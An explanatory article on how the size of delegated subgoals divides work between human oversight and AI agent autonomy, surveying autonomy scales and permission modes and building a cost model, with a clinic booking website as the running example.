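# Subgoal size in AI delegation: how it divides work between human oversight and AI autonomy

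## What subgoal size is and what it changes

Subgoal size, also called granularity, is the amount of work an AI system does between one human instruction and the next, measured by the time a skilled person would need to do it. Renaming a variable in a program is a subgoal of about a minute, while building the whole program is a subgoal of days or weeks. Subgoal size determines who does the planning, how much human attention the work takes, and how long a task the AI system must complete without help.

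For example, the owner of a small clinic might want a booking website with patient accounts, a calendar of free appointments, a booking form, email reminders and an administration page for the staff. This is a project of about 40 working hours, and the owner could hand it to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs, in four ways.

| Piece handed over | Example | Human instructions | Task the AI must carry through |
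|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | Add a phone number to the patient table | 800 | 3 minutes |
| Half-hour function | List a doctor's free slots for a given week | 80 | 30 minutes |
| One-day feature | Email each patient the day before an appointment | 5 | 8 hours |
| Whole project | Build the booking website | 1 | 40 hours |

Each count is the 40 hours divided by the size of the piece, and the three minutes for a typical command is a guess. The counts are minimums, since any piece that comes back wrong needs at least one more instruction.

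Most of the reduction in instructions comes from the first increase in subgoal size. Moving from commands to functions removes 720 instructions, moving from functions to features removes 75, and handing over the whole project removes four more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human work. Outside that range, it rises roughly with the logarithm of the task's length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the clinic website, moving from single commands to half-hour functions seems to save many instructions while adding little difficulty, whereas moving from functions to one-day features saves far fewer and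 makes the work significantly harder for the AI.

If the agent stops ten hours into the project to ask whether patients may cancel online, the owner's answer counts as a new instruction, and the owner has in effect handed over the project in two pieces. Such stops are common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent Claude Code and other agents built on its models, found that Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches. A click that approves an action the agent has already chosen does not count as an instruction, and neither does a message between machines. Some agents, called orchestrators, split a goal into subgoals and assign them to other agents, called subagents. If an orchestrator splits the website into 80 half-hour functions, the subgoal size is still 40 hours, because no person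 divided the work.

### Human time and time horizon

Human time is the time people spend specifying, approving, reviewing and repairing delegated work. It does not fall in proportion to the number of instructions. If each command takes two minutes to write and check, 800 commands take almost 27 hours, two thirds of the time the project would take by hand. The single instruction for the whole website is a much longer document if the owner writes it properly, because it has to cover details such as which staff may see which records and what happens when two patients pick the same slot.

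Vendors' advice reflects the effort of specifying a task. *How OpenAI uses Codex*, an account of how the company's engineers work with its coding agent, recommends asking for a plan before any large change and writing requests like issues for colleagues, with file paths and component names. For tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe, OpenAI's developer guide suggests a planning mode in which the agent gathers context and asks clarifying questions before it writes any code, so the user specifies part of the task by answering them.

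In his talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a former director of AI at Tesla, said that a 1,000-line change was not useful to him however quickly it arrived, because he still had to review it for bugs and security problems, which made him the bottleneck. He preferred to work in small chunks, one concrete thing at a time. Agents have improved a great deal since then and make fewer mistakes, but an owner who wants to know what the code does still has to read it or trust some other check.

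How much work a mistake takes to repair depends on when somebody notices it. Suppose the agent builds the calendar assuming that every appointment lasts half an hour, but the clinic also offers hour-long ones. An owner who looks at each feature catches this after a day's work, while one who waits for the finished website may find the same assumption in the booking form, the reminders and the administration page.

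The other half of the trade-off is how much the AI system can do alone. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025 and estimates it from agents' success rates on tasks of varying length. If projects the size of the clinic website resembled METR's tasks, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would fail at about half of them. But according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work. Task length is also based on how long a skilled person with little prior knowledge of the project, such as a new hire, would take. Someone who already knows the code would often need less time.

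METR counts work as one long task only when its parts depend on each other. By its definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could do them in parallel. Debugging a complex system is closer to a long task, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The clinic website is a 40-hour task to the extent that its parts depend on each other, as the reminders depend on how the booking form stores appointments. If the owner sent a single message asking for 80 unrelated half-hour functions, the subgoal would hold 40 hours of work, but the agent would need a time horizon of only half an hour. At a 50% success rate, it would fail on about 40 of them.

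*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) calls human completion time the most useful framework for making test results intuitive. But Cotra, who works at METR, wonders whether the concept starts to break down for tasks of several full-time weeks, and notes that a typical one-hour task is nearly impossible to subdivide. At the small end of the table, someone who splits an hour of debugging into three-minute commands must therefore already have worked out most of the solution, leaving the AI only to type it.

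### Task size, approvals, running time and possible damage

An agent's autonomy involves several things that can vary separately: the size of the task, how often the agent's actions need approval, how long it runs, and how much damage it could do. People often treat these as a single scale, as Karpathy does with his "autonomy slider". In Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, the user can accept a suggested completion, have the AI rewrite a selected chunk or a whole file, or let it change anything in the code base. Each step gives the AI more work and less supervision, which is a convenient way to combine them in an editor.

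Approval depends on the permission mode, a setting that decides which of an agent's actions need a person's consent before they run. Anthropic explains that Claude Code requires the user to approve each action by default. Under auto-approve, actions run without that step. Suppose the clinic's owner hands over the whole website and keeps the default. The subgoal is 40 hours long, and the agent chooses the design and the order of work, but the owner may click through a thousand approvals. At ten seconds each, the owner would spend nearly three hours judging steps in a plan the agent made. The owner could instead turn on auto-approve and ask for a three-minute change. The subgoal is then tiny, and nobody approves anything. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same separation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, where they describe autonomy as a design decision. They say a highly capable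 agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

Running time is the easiest of these to confuse with task size, because both are measured in hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. One engineer quoted by OpenAI said that Codex replaced every use of an outdated function in minutes, a job that would have taken hours by hand. But an agent told to run a slow set of tests may spend all night on a task that would take a minute of human effort. So although OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes single Codex runs of more than six hours on one task, often while the staff slept, the running time alone doesn't show how much human work each run replaced.

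Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, at nearly five hours. These figures are not comparable because the first measures elapsed time in everyday use, where users interrupt and the agent pauses to ask questions, while the second measures task difficulty. A faster version of the same model would shorten the turn without changing the size of the task.

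The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach. The clinic website's reminder feature is a day's work whether the agent tests it on invented addresses or on the clinic's real patients, but a bug can send 2,000 people to the wrong appointment only in the second case. Feng, McDonald and Zhang imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may do sums in the background all day without supervision, so it has a lot of autonomy but very little power to act.

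Usage data show the same split. Anthropic had its model Claude score almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) for risk and for autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Requests to move containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The scores are useful mainly for comparing actions with one another, and some of the riskier calls were probably tests. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. That takes a person a minute, so keeping subgoals small does not by itself limit the damage an agent can do.

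In practice these quantities tend to move together. Anthropic observes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. An owner who delegates whole projects therefore has a strong reason to loosen the permission mode as well. But this pattern comes from how people design and use products, and other arrangements are possible. For example, an agent could carry out a 40-hour task in an isolated copy of the system, with no approvals and no access to real patients.

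### Whether subgoal size settles short of whole projects

The tasks people delegate to AI have been getting larger. OpenAI's account of its own engineers, written while Codex was still a research preview, recommended tasks of about an hour or a few hundred lines of code and predicted that the size would increase. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimated that by May 2026, 80.6% of individual users had made a request for work that would take a person more than half an hour, and 70.2% had made one for more than an hour of work. The share asking for more than eight hours of work grew fastest, though from a low base. These are shares of users, not requests, so someone who sends fifty small commands and one large job is counted as delegating large jobs.

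AI capabilities have grown faster than some close observers expected. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. The best models now finish tasks the size of the clinic project, which take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At that rate, the fivefold step from a one-day feature to the whole website takes a little over eight months. The same update reported much weaker results on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design evaluations for its research, it considered none of the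 designs good enough to use.

As AI systems handle longer tasks and human time stays expensive, the central question is whether subgoal size will settle anywhere short of whole projects. Subgoals may keep growing, since each gain in time horizon makes larger pieces workable and larger pieces need fewer instructions. Their size may settle if specifying and checking a large piece takes more human time than giving fewer instructions saves, or if some decisions stay with people however capable the agent becomes. For example, whether the clinic lets patients cancel online is the owner's decision, even when the agent could make a sensible guess.

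AI safety researchers care about subgoal size because small subgoals leave the long-range planning with people, which may give an AI system less room to pursue plans of its own. Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe this division of labor at the lowest of their levels of autonomy, where the user decides to read the existing reports before looking for data and the agent helps with each step, even if it could have drawn up the plan itself. For the clinic website, an owner who plans down to the level of functions has to give at least 80 instructions instead of one. The owner may hand the planning to the AI to save that time, which is a reason unrelated to safety.

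## Scales of autonomy and what they leave out

Since the 1970s, engineers have ranked the ways people and machines share control, and many scales for AI agents build on that work. The scales rank systems by who makes each decision. The best-known ones don't measure how much work the machine does between decisions, so two systems at the same level can need very different amounts of human time.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up a ten-level scale for remotely controlled underwater vehicles, which later authors usually quote in a shortened form. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. At level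 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Sheridan and Verplank thought full autonomy was out of reach for undersea work because nobody then knew how to build such a machine. The scale is still in use, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) maps its own five levels to it.

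A single number poorly describes a system that does part of a job alone and leaves the rest to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rated four stages separately: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Suppose the clinic buys software that fills appointments after late cancellations. The software reads the calendar and ranks the waiting list without help, which puts it near the top of the scale for the first two stages. It then suggests one patient, and the receptionist decides and makes the call, so the software is at level 4 for choosing and level 1 for carrying out. These ratings show which part of the work the receptionist still does, but they would be the same if the software suggested a new timetable for the whole month.

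### The user's role in five levels

Feng, McDonald and Zhang base the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* on what the user does while the agent works.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | Direct all the work; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks, take over the agent's work at any time |
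| 3. Consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4. Approver | Agent | Approve consequential actions, supply passwords, resolve problems that stop the agent |
| 5. Observer | Agent | Read the activity log and shut the agent down |

They illustrate the levels with a single request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A collaborator might keep the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. A consultant can ask the agent to postpone the data analysis until the research questions are ready, and the agent then revises its plan. At level 4, the agent shows its plan without inviting comments. It also picks a format for the report and asks the user to approve or reject it, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. An observer receives only the finished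 report.

All five versions use the same model, tools, environment and request, which supports the paper's claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. The separation also holds for weak agents, which can run unsupervised on simple, well-defined tasks.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned a similar idea into a review procedure for their employer, ExxonMobil. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs someone's approval. The agent's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it may receive, and reviewers choose a lower one if the risk is too great. Two equally capable agents can receive different levels because a coding agent's changes to a version-control system are easy to reverse, while commands to a chemical plant are not. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that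 who authorized an action doesn't affect whether it can be undone.

Design and capability are harder to separate when measuring an agent's level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang observe that evaluations of agents rely mainly on capability benchmarks, and they propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. But a better model in the same product would pass with less help and get a higher level, even though the design hadn't changed. The result also depends on how long the tasks are. The same agent might be level 5 on half-hour functions, which it can write alone, and level 3 on the 40-hour website, where it needs the user as a consultant.

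The same paper proposes using these evaluations to support autonomy certificates, which state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it behaves at, say, level 3 and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or METR, would run private tests and issue the certificate if the agent's behavior matched the evidence. The developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or environment, because an agent that gains the ability to edit a database, for example, meets new situations in which it should ask first. Certificates could also help developers combine agents, since in a group of only level 1 agents, for example, all of them would be waiting for instructions.

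A certificate of this kind would limit an agent's level of autonomy but not the size of its task. The level can also be a poor guide to risk, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang themselves point out. An agent that can earn its own revenue once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

Other groups already use the five levels without the certificates. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalog of deployed agents, includes only agents at level 2 or above, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the levels to help companies sort their agents by risk. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) objects that work on agent autonomy mostly considers the agent and its immediate user, who may not be the person who chose the level. The clinic's owner might pick level 4 to save time, and the receptionist might then spend the day answering approval requests.

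### Objections to full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank agents by how much the model controls the program around it in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). At the lowest level, the program just prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between two paths, selects tools and their inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The researchers reviewed product descriptions and earlier research with values such as accuracy, privacy and safety in mind. They concluded that risks to people increase as users give up more control.

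Mitchell and colleagues argue against the top level mainly on grounds of security and safety. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches that nobody foresaw, and actions that seem safe one by one can combine into something harmful. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They based their ratings on the literature, not on accident counts, so they give reasons to expect more harm at higher levels but can't show how much more.

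*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) also opposes full autonomy, but uses the term for AI that can develop its own objectives. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes the more moderate position that full autonomy is premature.

In reply, Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but describe two exceptions. The agent might work in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world, or the material might be so complex that a user's involvement would add errors. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) calls the concerns genuine but argues that agents can work within a scope their users have delegated, with authenticated credentials and a duty to serve those users. This seems compatible with the position of Mitchell and colleagues, who also accept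 agents under some human control. Mitchell and colleagues disagree more directly with people who want fully autonomous artificial general intelligence to help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, because they think humans should keep some control even then.

Part of the dispute is about what "fully autonomous" means. Any coding agent writes and runs code, which matches the top level in Mitchell and colleagues' table even if the clinic's owner only wants a phone number column and approves every command. The same agent is at level 1 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. Mitchell and colleagues' written definition is narrower than their table, covering only agents that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to an isolated copy of the clinic's system would arguably not qualify, however long its task.

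### A separate axis for running many agents

Engineers who use coding agents have made their own scales. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, discusses programmer Steve Yegge's popular ladder, which runs from using no AI to building one's own orchestrator. Osmani considers it a fairly good measure for early 2026, but a single rung can't show how well someone coordinates many agents, so he uses two axes. Agency is how far one agent goes on its own, and orchestration is how many agents run and who coordinates them. An engineer who leaves one agent to speed up a web page overnight is high on agency and low on orchestration.

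Osmani then arranges six levels on a single ascending scale. The agent makes suggestions at level 0, acts with approval at level 1, takes on a bounded task at level 2 and pursues a measurable goal at level 3. At level 4, several agents work in parallel, and at level 5, a manager agent assigns the work and calls on people only for exceptions.

The second axis counts agents but doesn't measure the size of their tasks. A half-hour function and a one-day feature both fit level 2 if the owner defines what a finished result looks like. At level 4, the owner could have five agents build one-day features or 80 agents write half-hour functions. Osmani says the biggest bottleneck at this level is dividing up the work, because agents with overlapping pieces make conflicting changes. If the owner divides the work, 80 pieces will probably take much more human time than five.

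### Two systems on the same level

Suppose two owners each want the same clinic website, which would take a skilled person 40 hours to build. Each owner names the next piece of work, and the agent proposes a way to do it and goes ahead if the owner approves. Both systems are at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, even though the first owner hands over one minute of work at a time and the second hands over a day's work.

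The first owner approves 2,400 pieces and the second approves five. If a one-minute piece takes 20 seconds to name and approve, the first owner spends more than 13 hours on the project. If a one-day piece takes an hour to describe and check, the second spends five hours. The first agent has to work correctly for only a minute before the owner looks again, while the second has to complete eight-hour tasks, 480 times as long.

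Rating the four stages separately wouldn't distinguish the two systems either, since the owner and the agent do the same kinds of work in both. On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, both owners look like operators, because they decide what comes next and the agent does nothing without approval. The second agent arguably belongs on a higher level because it plans a whole day's work by itself. That depends on where long-term planning ends and short-term planning begins, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang list as an open question for level 1. To answer it, they would have to say how large a piece of work an operator can hand over.

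The problem also arises when the agent makes the whole plan and stops only for approval. It might stop after every minute of work for one user and after every day of work for another. The subgoal is 40 hours in both cases and both users are approvers, but they spend very different amounts of time approving. A mistake can go unnoticed for a minute of work in the first case and a day of work in the second.

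### How a scale could include size

Some frameworks include something like subgoal size. A 2007 framework for unmanned systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates mission complexity separately from independence from humans and environmental difficulty. But complexity doesn't measure the amount of work, since a simple seabed survey can take weeks. Zheng and colleagues list a task scope for each of their levels, from a single local task at the bottom to a whole organization at the top. Because scope and authority rise together, no level describes an agent that handles an entire system under close supervision.

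A measure from robotics is more useful here. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect tolerance (NT), the time a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time the person spends on the robot between those periods. The share of the person's time that one robot takes up is

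IE / (IE + NT)

and the number of robots one person can run, called fan-out, is the inverse, (IE + NT) / IE. A robot that needs one minute of instruction and then works for nine takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person could in theory run ten of them.

Raising neglect tolerance doesn't always save human time. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take more time than the user gains. An owner who has to write a very detailed specification for the whole website may have the same problem. Measured neglect time also depends on trust, because a user who doubts the robot steps in sooner.

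Another problem with using neglect tolerance for AI agents is that it measures running time. Suppose the owner spends an hour describing and checking the email reminders, and the agent builds them in 40 minutes. The agent then takes up 60% of the owner's time, and the fan-out is about 1.7. If a slower agent needs four hours for the same feature, the share drops to 20% and the fan-out rises to 5, although the owner still spends an hour and gets the same result. Olsen and Goodrich also noticed that slowing a robot down can increase its neglect tolerance. A scale for AI agents should therefore measure the work between instructions by how long a skilled person would take to do it.

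Osmani recommends tracking the average time between interventions and the number of agent actions per human instruction. Both are easy to record, but the first again depends on the agent's speed, and an action can be anything from opening a file to running a full test suite. He also lists review time per accepted change and the rate of rework, which cover much of the time people spend.

Besides the level, a scale would have to include the size of a typical piece of work, the human time spent on it, and the unassisted success rate, the share of pieces the agent completes without a person stepping in. Size is probably the hardest to measure, because someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken a person. Evaluators could get the other two figures by running assisted evaluations on tasks of several lengths and timing the standby user. A certificate could then allow an agent to work,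 for example, at level 4 on pieces of up to eight hours and at level 2 on anything longer.

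## A cost model of the best subgoal size

A simple model can show how the best subgoal size depends on an agent's time horizon and on how long people spend specifying and reviewing work. The model is illustrative, and its inputs are round numbers, not measurements. Suppose a person divides a long project into equal pieces, each of which would take a skilled human g hours. Writing the instruction for a piece takes c hours, whatever its size. Reviewing an attempt takes r hours for each of the piece's g hours. The person catches every failure, discards it and has the agent start that piece again, which takes the same time as the first attempt.

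The chance that an attempt succeeds is 2^(−g/h), where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. This curve comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), where it fit METR's first results roughly as well as METR's own curve did. It assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that if no fatal error has happened so far, the chance of one in the next minute is the same at every point in the task. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete 84% of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and a quarter of 32-hour tasks. Real agents may not fail in exactly this way, but the curve keeps the algebra short.

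An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, which here is 2^(g/h). Each attempt costs the person c + rg hours. Dividing by g gives the human time per hour of work:

T = (c/g + r) × 2^(g/h)

Larger pieces spread the effort of writing an instruction over more work, so c/g falls. They also fail more often, so the number of attempts rises.

### Deriving the best size

The best size is the g that makes T smallest. It is easier to minimize the logarithm of T, which has its minimum at the same place:

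ln T = ln(c + rg) − ln g + (g/h) ln 2

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

r/(c + rg) − 1/g + (ln 2)/h = 0

The first two terms combine into −c/(g(c + rg)), which leaves

g(c + rg) = ch/ln 2

If review takes no time, r is zero and c cancels out. The best size is then h/ln 2, or about 1.44h, so it grows in proportion to the horizon. At that size, only 37% of attempts succeed. The person throws away nearly two attempts on average for each one kept, which is worthwhile because another attempt requires only another instruction.

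If r is above zero, the equation is a quadratic in g, and its positive solution is

g = (c/2r) × (√(1 + 4rh/(c ln 2)) − 1)

For long horizons, the best subgoal size is close to √(ch/(r ln 2)), so an agent with four times the horizon should get pieces only about twice as large. Human time can't fall below r hours per hour of work, because the person would still have to review the work even if every attempt succeeded.

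Computer engineers faced a similar problem long before AI agents. A program that runs for days saves its state at checkpoints so that a crash doesn't force it to start over. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the best interval is about √(2δM), where δ is the time a checkpoint takes and M is the average time between failures. For an IBM installation that failed every 14.7 hours and needed 15 seconds per checkpoint, the best interval was 21 minutes. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, added that when a checkpoint takes at least twice as long as M, the best interval is about M itself. For an agent that follows Ord's curve, M is h/ln 2, which is also the best subgoal size given above for r = 0. The rules agree because in both cases the fixed overhead of each attempt outweighs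 everything that depends on the length of the piece.

### What changes as agents improve

Suppose an instruction takes six minutes to write (c = 0.1) and review takes six minutes per hour of work (r = 0.1). In the last row of the table, review takes only 1.2 minutes per hour of work (r = 0.02).

| 50% horizon | Review per hour of work | Best subgoal size | Attempts that succeed | Human time per hour of work |
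|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 0.8 hours | 57% | 23.5 minutes |
| 16 hours | 6 minutes | 4.3 hours | 83% | 8.9 minutes |
| 40 hours | 6 minutes | 7.1 hours | 88% | 7.7 minutes |
| 16 hours | 1.2 minutes | 8.5 hours | 69% | 2.8 minutes |

On the 40-hour clinic website, the owner would spend almost 16 hours with the first agent and about six with the second. Cutting review to 1.2 minutes per hour would bring the owner's time below two hours.

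For the one-hour agent, doubling the horizon saves 6.9 minutes of human time per hour of work, while halving review saves 5.5. For the 16-hour agent, doubling the horizon saves only 0.9 minutes and halving review saves 3.7, because most of the remaining human time goes on review. The amount of review therefore becomes more important than the size of subgoals for saving human time.

The exact size also matters less with the 16-hour agent, since any piece between two and eight hours has a cost within about 10% of the minimum. An owner who likes to hand over a feature at a time therefore has little reason to change.

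With six minutes of review per hour, handing over the whole clinic website becomes better than splitting it into two halves only at a horizon of about 575 hours, nearly four doublings beyond 40. With 1.2 minutes of review, the necessary horizon falls to about 130 hours, and with no review it is 20 hours. Review raises the necessary horizon because the time spent reviewing rejected work is wasted. At six minutes per hour, that is four hours for the whole website and two for a half.

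Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort stays proportional to the size of a task until an agent can handle the whole task alone. In one set of simulations, 30% of decisions were new to the agent and needed a person's input. A more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but a task twice as long still took twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this result follows from the assumptions. One of those assumptions adds a term to the cost model. A longer task also takes longer to specify, because it contains more decisions that only the person can make. If each hour of work needs s hours of such decisions, the floor on human time rises from r to r + s. Automated tests can reduce r but not s, because an agent can't learn from them whether the clinic wants patients to cancel online.

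The model leaves out the cost of machine time. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator of agent costs, starts with 80 agent actions per hour of human work, $0.22 per action, and $150 per hour for a person. At those rates, the computing for one attempt costs as much as about seven minutes of human time for each hour of work. Because this cost grows with the size of the piece and recurs with every attempt, it would add to r and make the best pieces smaller. Cheaper machine time therefore makes the best subgoals larger, even when review time doesn't change.

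### Errors that review misses

Suppose instead that review catches nine failures in ten, and that each missed failure takes ten hours to fix later. With the 16-hour agent and six minutes of review, human time rises from 8.9 to 11.5 minutes. The best subgoal size stays at about 4.3 hours, because halving the size doubles the number of subgoals but roughly halves each one's chance of failure, so about as many errors get through.

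Size matters more if a missed error does more damage in a larger piece, for example because the agent has built more on top of the error. If a missed failure wastes 2.5 hours for each hour of work in the piece, the best size falls to about 2.5 hours.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long to check a draft when each further minute is less likely to turn up an error that earlier minutes missed. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, the best amount of checking lets errors through at the same 0.85% rate however good the AI is, so a better AI reduces checking time but not the final error rate. A tenfold fall in the AI's error rate saves only about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft.

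Reducing r to zero also requires evidence. In Lijo's example, a person would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. A person who thinks the AI's error rate is a tenth of the true rate saves about 12 minutes of clock time per draft in the example, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once errors surface. Lijo tested this pattern with an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures. When told the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when given the correct rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. People may react less strongly to a stated error rate than a model that has the costs in its prompt.

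The reviewer may also not be the person harmed by missed errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate and how hard to check, while the employer cares about the outcome. Because checking takes effort, a worker who is bad at finding errors may rationally delegate and barely check, even when this makes the employer worse off. A small difference in checking ability can switch a worker from manual work to delegation. If the clinic's owner pays a contractor to supervise the agent, the contractor's best subgoal size may therefore be larger than the owner's.

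### Damage that no retry can undo

In the model, the agent can redo any failed work, but an email to 2,000 patients cannot be unsent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a checkpoint after an irreversible action can only document the result. Reviewing finished pieces is therefore too late for such actions, however small the pieces are. The owner needs to approve the email before it goes out, but can still leave the rest of the reminder feature to the agent.

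*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how many actions to review. If the harm from one unreviewed action doesn't spread, it is best to review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, it can be best to review only some actions. For example, for a low-stakes agent whose expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the best share to review is about a fifth. The formula is conceptual, its inputs aren't based on data, and it treats all actions as equally dangerous. An owner who can judge how risky each action is, such as a database backup or a mass email, should do better by choosing which fifth to review.

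### Review that gets harder with size

The model so far assumes that review time grows in proportion to the work. This may be too optimistic for large pieces, since a reviewer has to keep more parts in mind and see how they fit together. Suppose a one-hour piece still takes six minutes to review, but each doubling in size multiplies review time by 2.3 instead of 2. With six-minute instructions, the best size then never exceeds 3.8 hours, even for an agent that never fails. Any review time that keeps growing faster than the work sets such a limit. The limit could keep subgoals well short of whole projects, however long agents' horizons become.

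Slower growth in review time has the opposite effect. If a test suite lets the owner judge a whole website as quickly as a single function, each attempt takes a fixed amount of time to review, and the best size is again 1.44h.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) report a relevant experiment in *When Should Users Check?*, though its tasks were short, at 8 to 16 steps. They built a model that schedules when an agent should ask its user to check a sequence of actions. If the user finds an error, they locate the first wrong action, and the agent redoes the work from there. In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the model's schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%.

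Each check took 38% less time under this schedule, because people had fewer recent steps to consider. But they checked more often, and total checking time rose. They still saved time overall because they spent less of it locating errors and redoing work. So a check takes longer when it covers more steps, but the results don't show that checking time grows faster than the number of steps. Some participants did say that long logs left them unsure where to look.

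Intermediate checks cut total time by about 29% when the agent erred early, but added 4.5% when it erred late. Luo and Ding (2026) reach a related conclusion mathematically in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*. In their model, the agent gradually loses track of what the person wants, and each review takes longer than the last because the draft has grown. For a fixed number of reviews, the best gaps between them then stay the same or grow as the work goes on. Their experiments on writing literature reviews and building web pages supported this. On the clinic website, the owner might check the patient records and booking form soon after the agent starts, and leave longer gaps once the basic design is settled. Equal pieces are best in the cost model only because it assumes that an hour of work takes as long to review at the end of a project as at the beginning.

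### Failures that come together

The model also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But an agent may fail because it doesn't understand how the clinic schedules doctors, and then it will probably fail again. In the extreme case, retrying never works and the person does every failed piece by hand. Human time per hour of work becomes

c/g + r + 1 − 2^(−g/h)

With a 16-hour horizon and c = r = 0.1, the best subgoal size falls from 4.3 to about 1.6 hours, and human time rises from 8.9 to 13.8 minutes.

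*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, estimates time savings in both ways. One estimate assumes that an expert reviews a single attempt and repairs the failures by hand, and the other allows unlimited retries. In the second, the expected time is the sum of the model's running time and the review time, divided by the success rate. This has the same form as the cost model. Lijo calculates that review alone would limit GPT-5's speedup on these tasks to 3.6 times, which corresponds to an r of about 0.28, nearly three times the value in most of the examples above.

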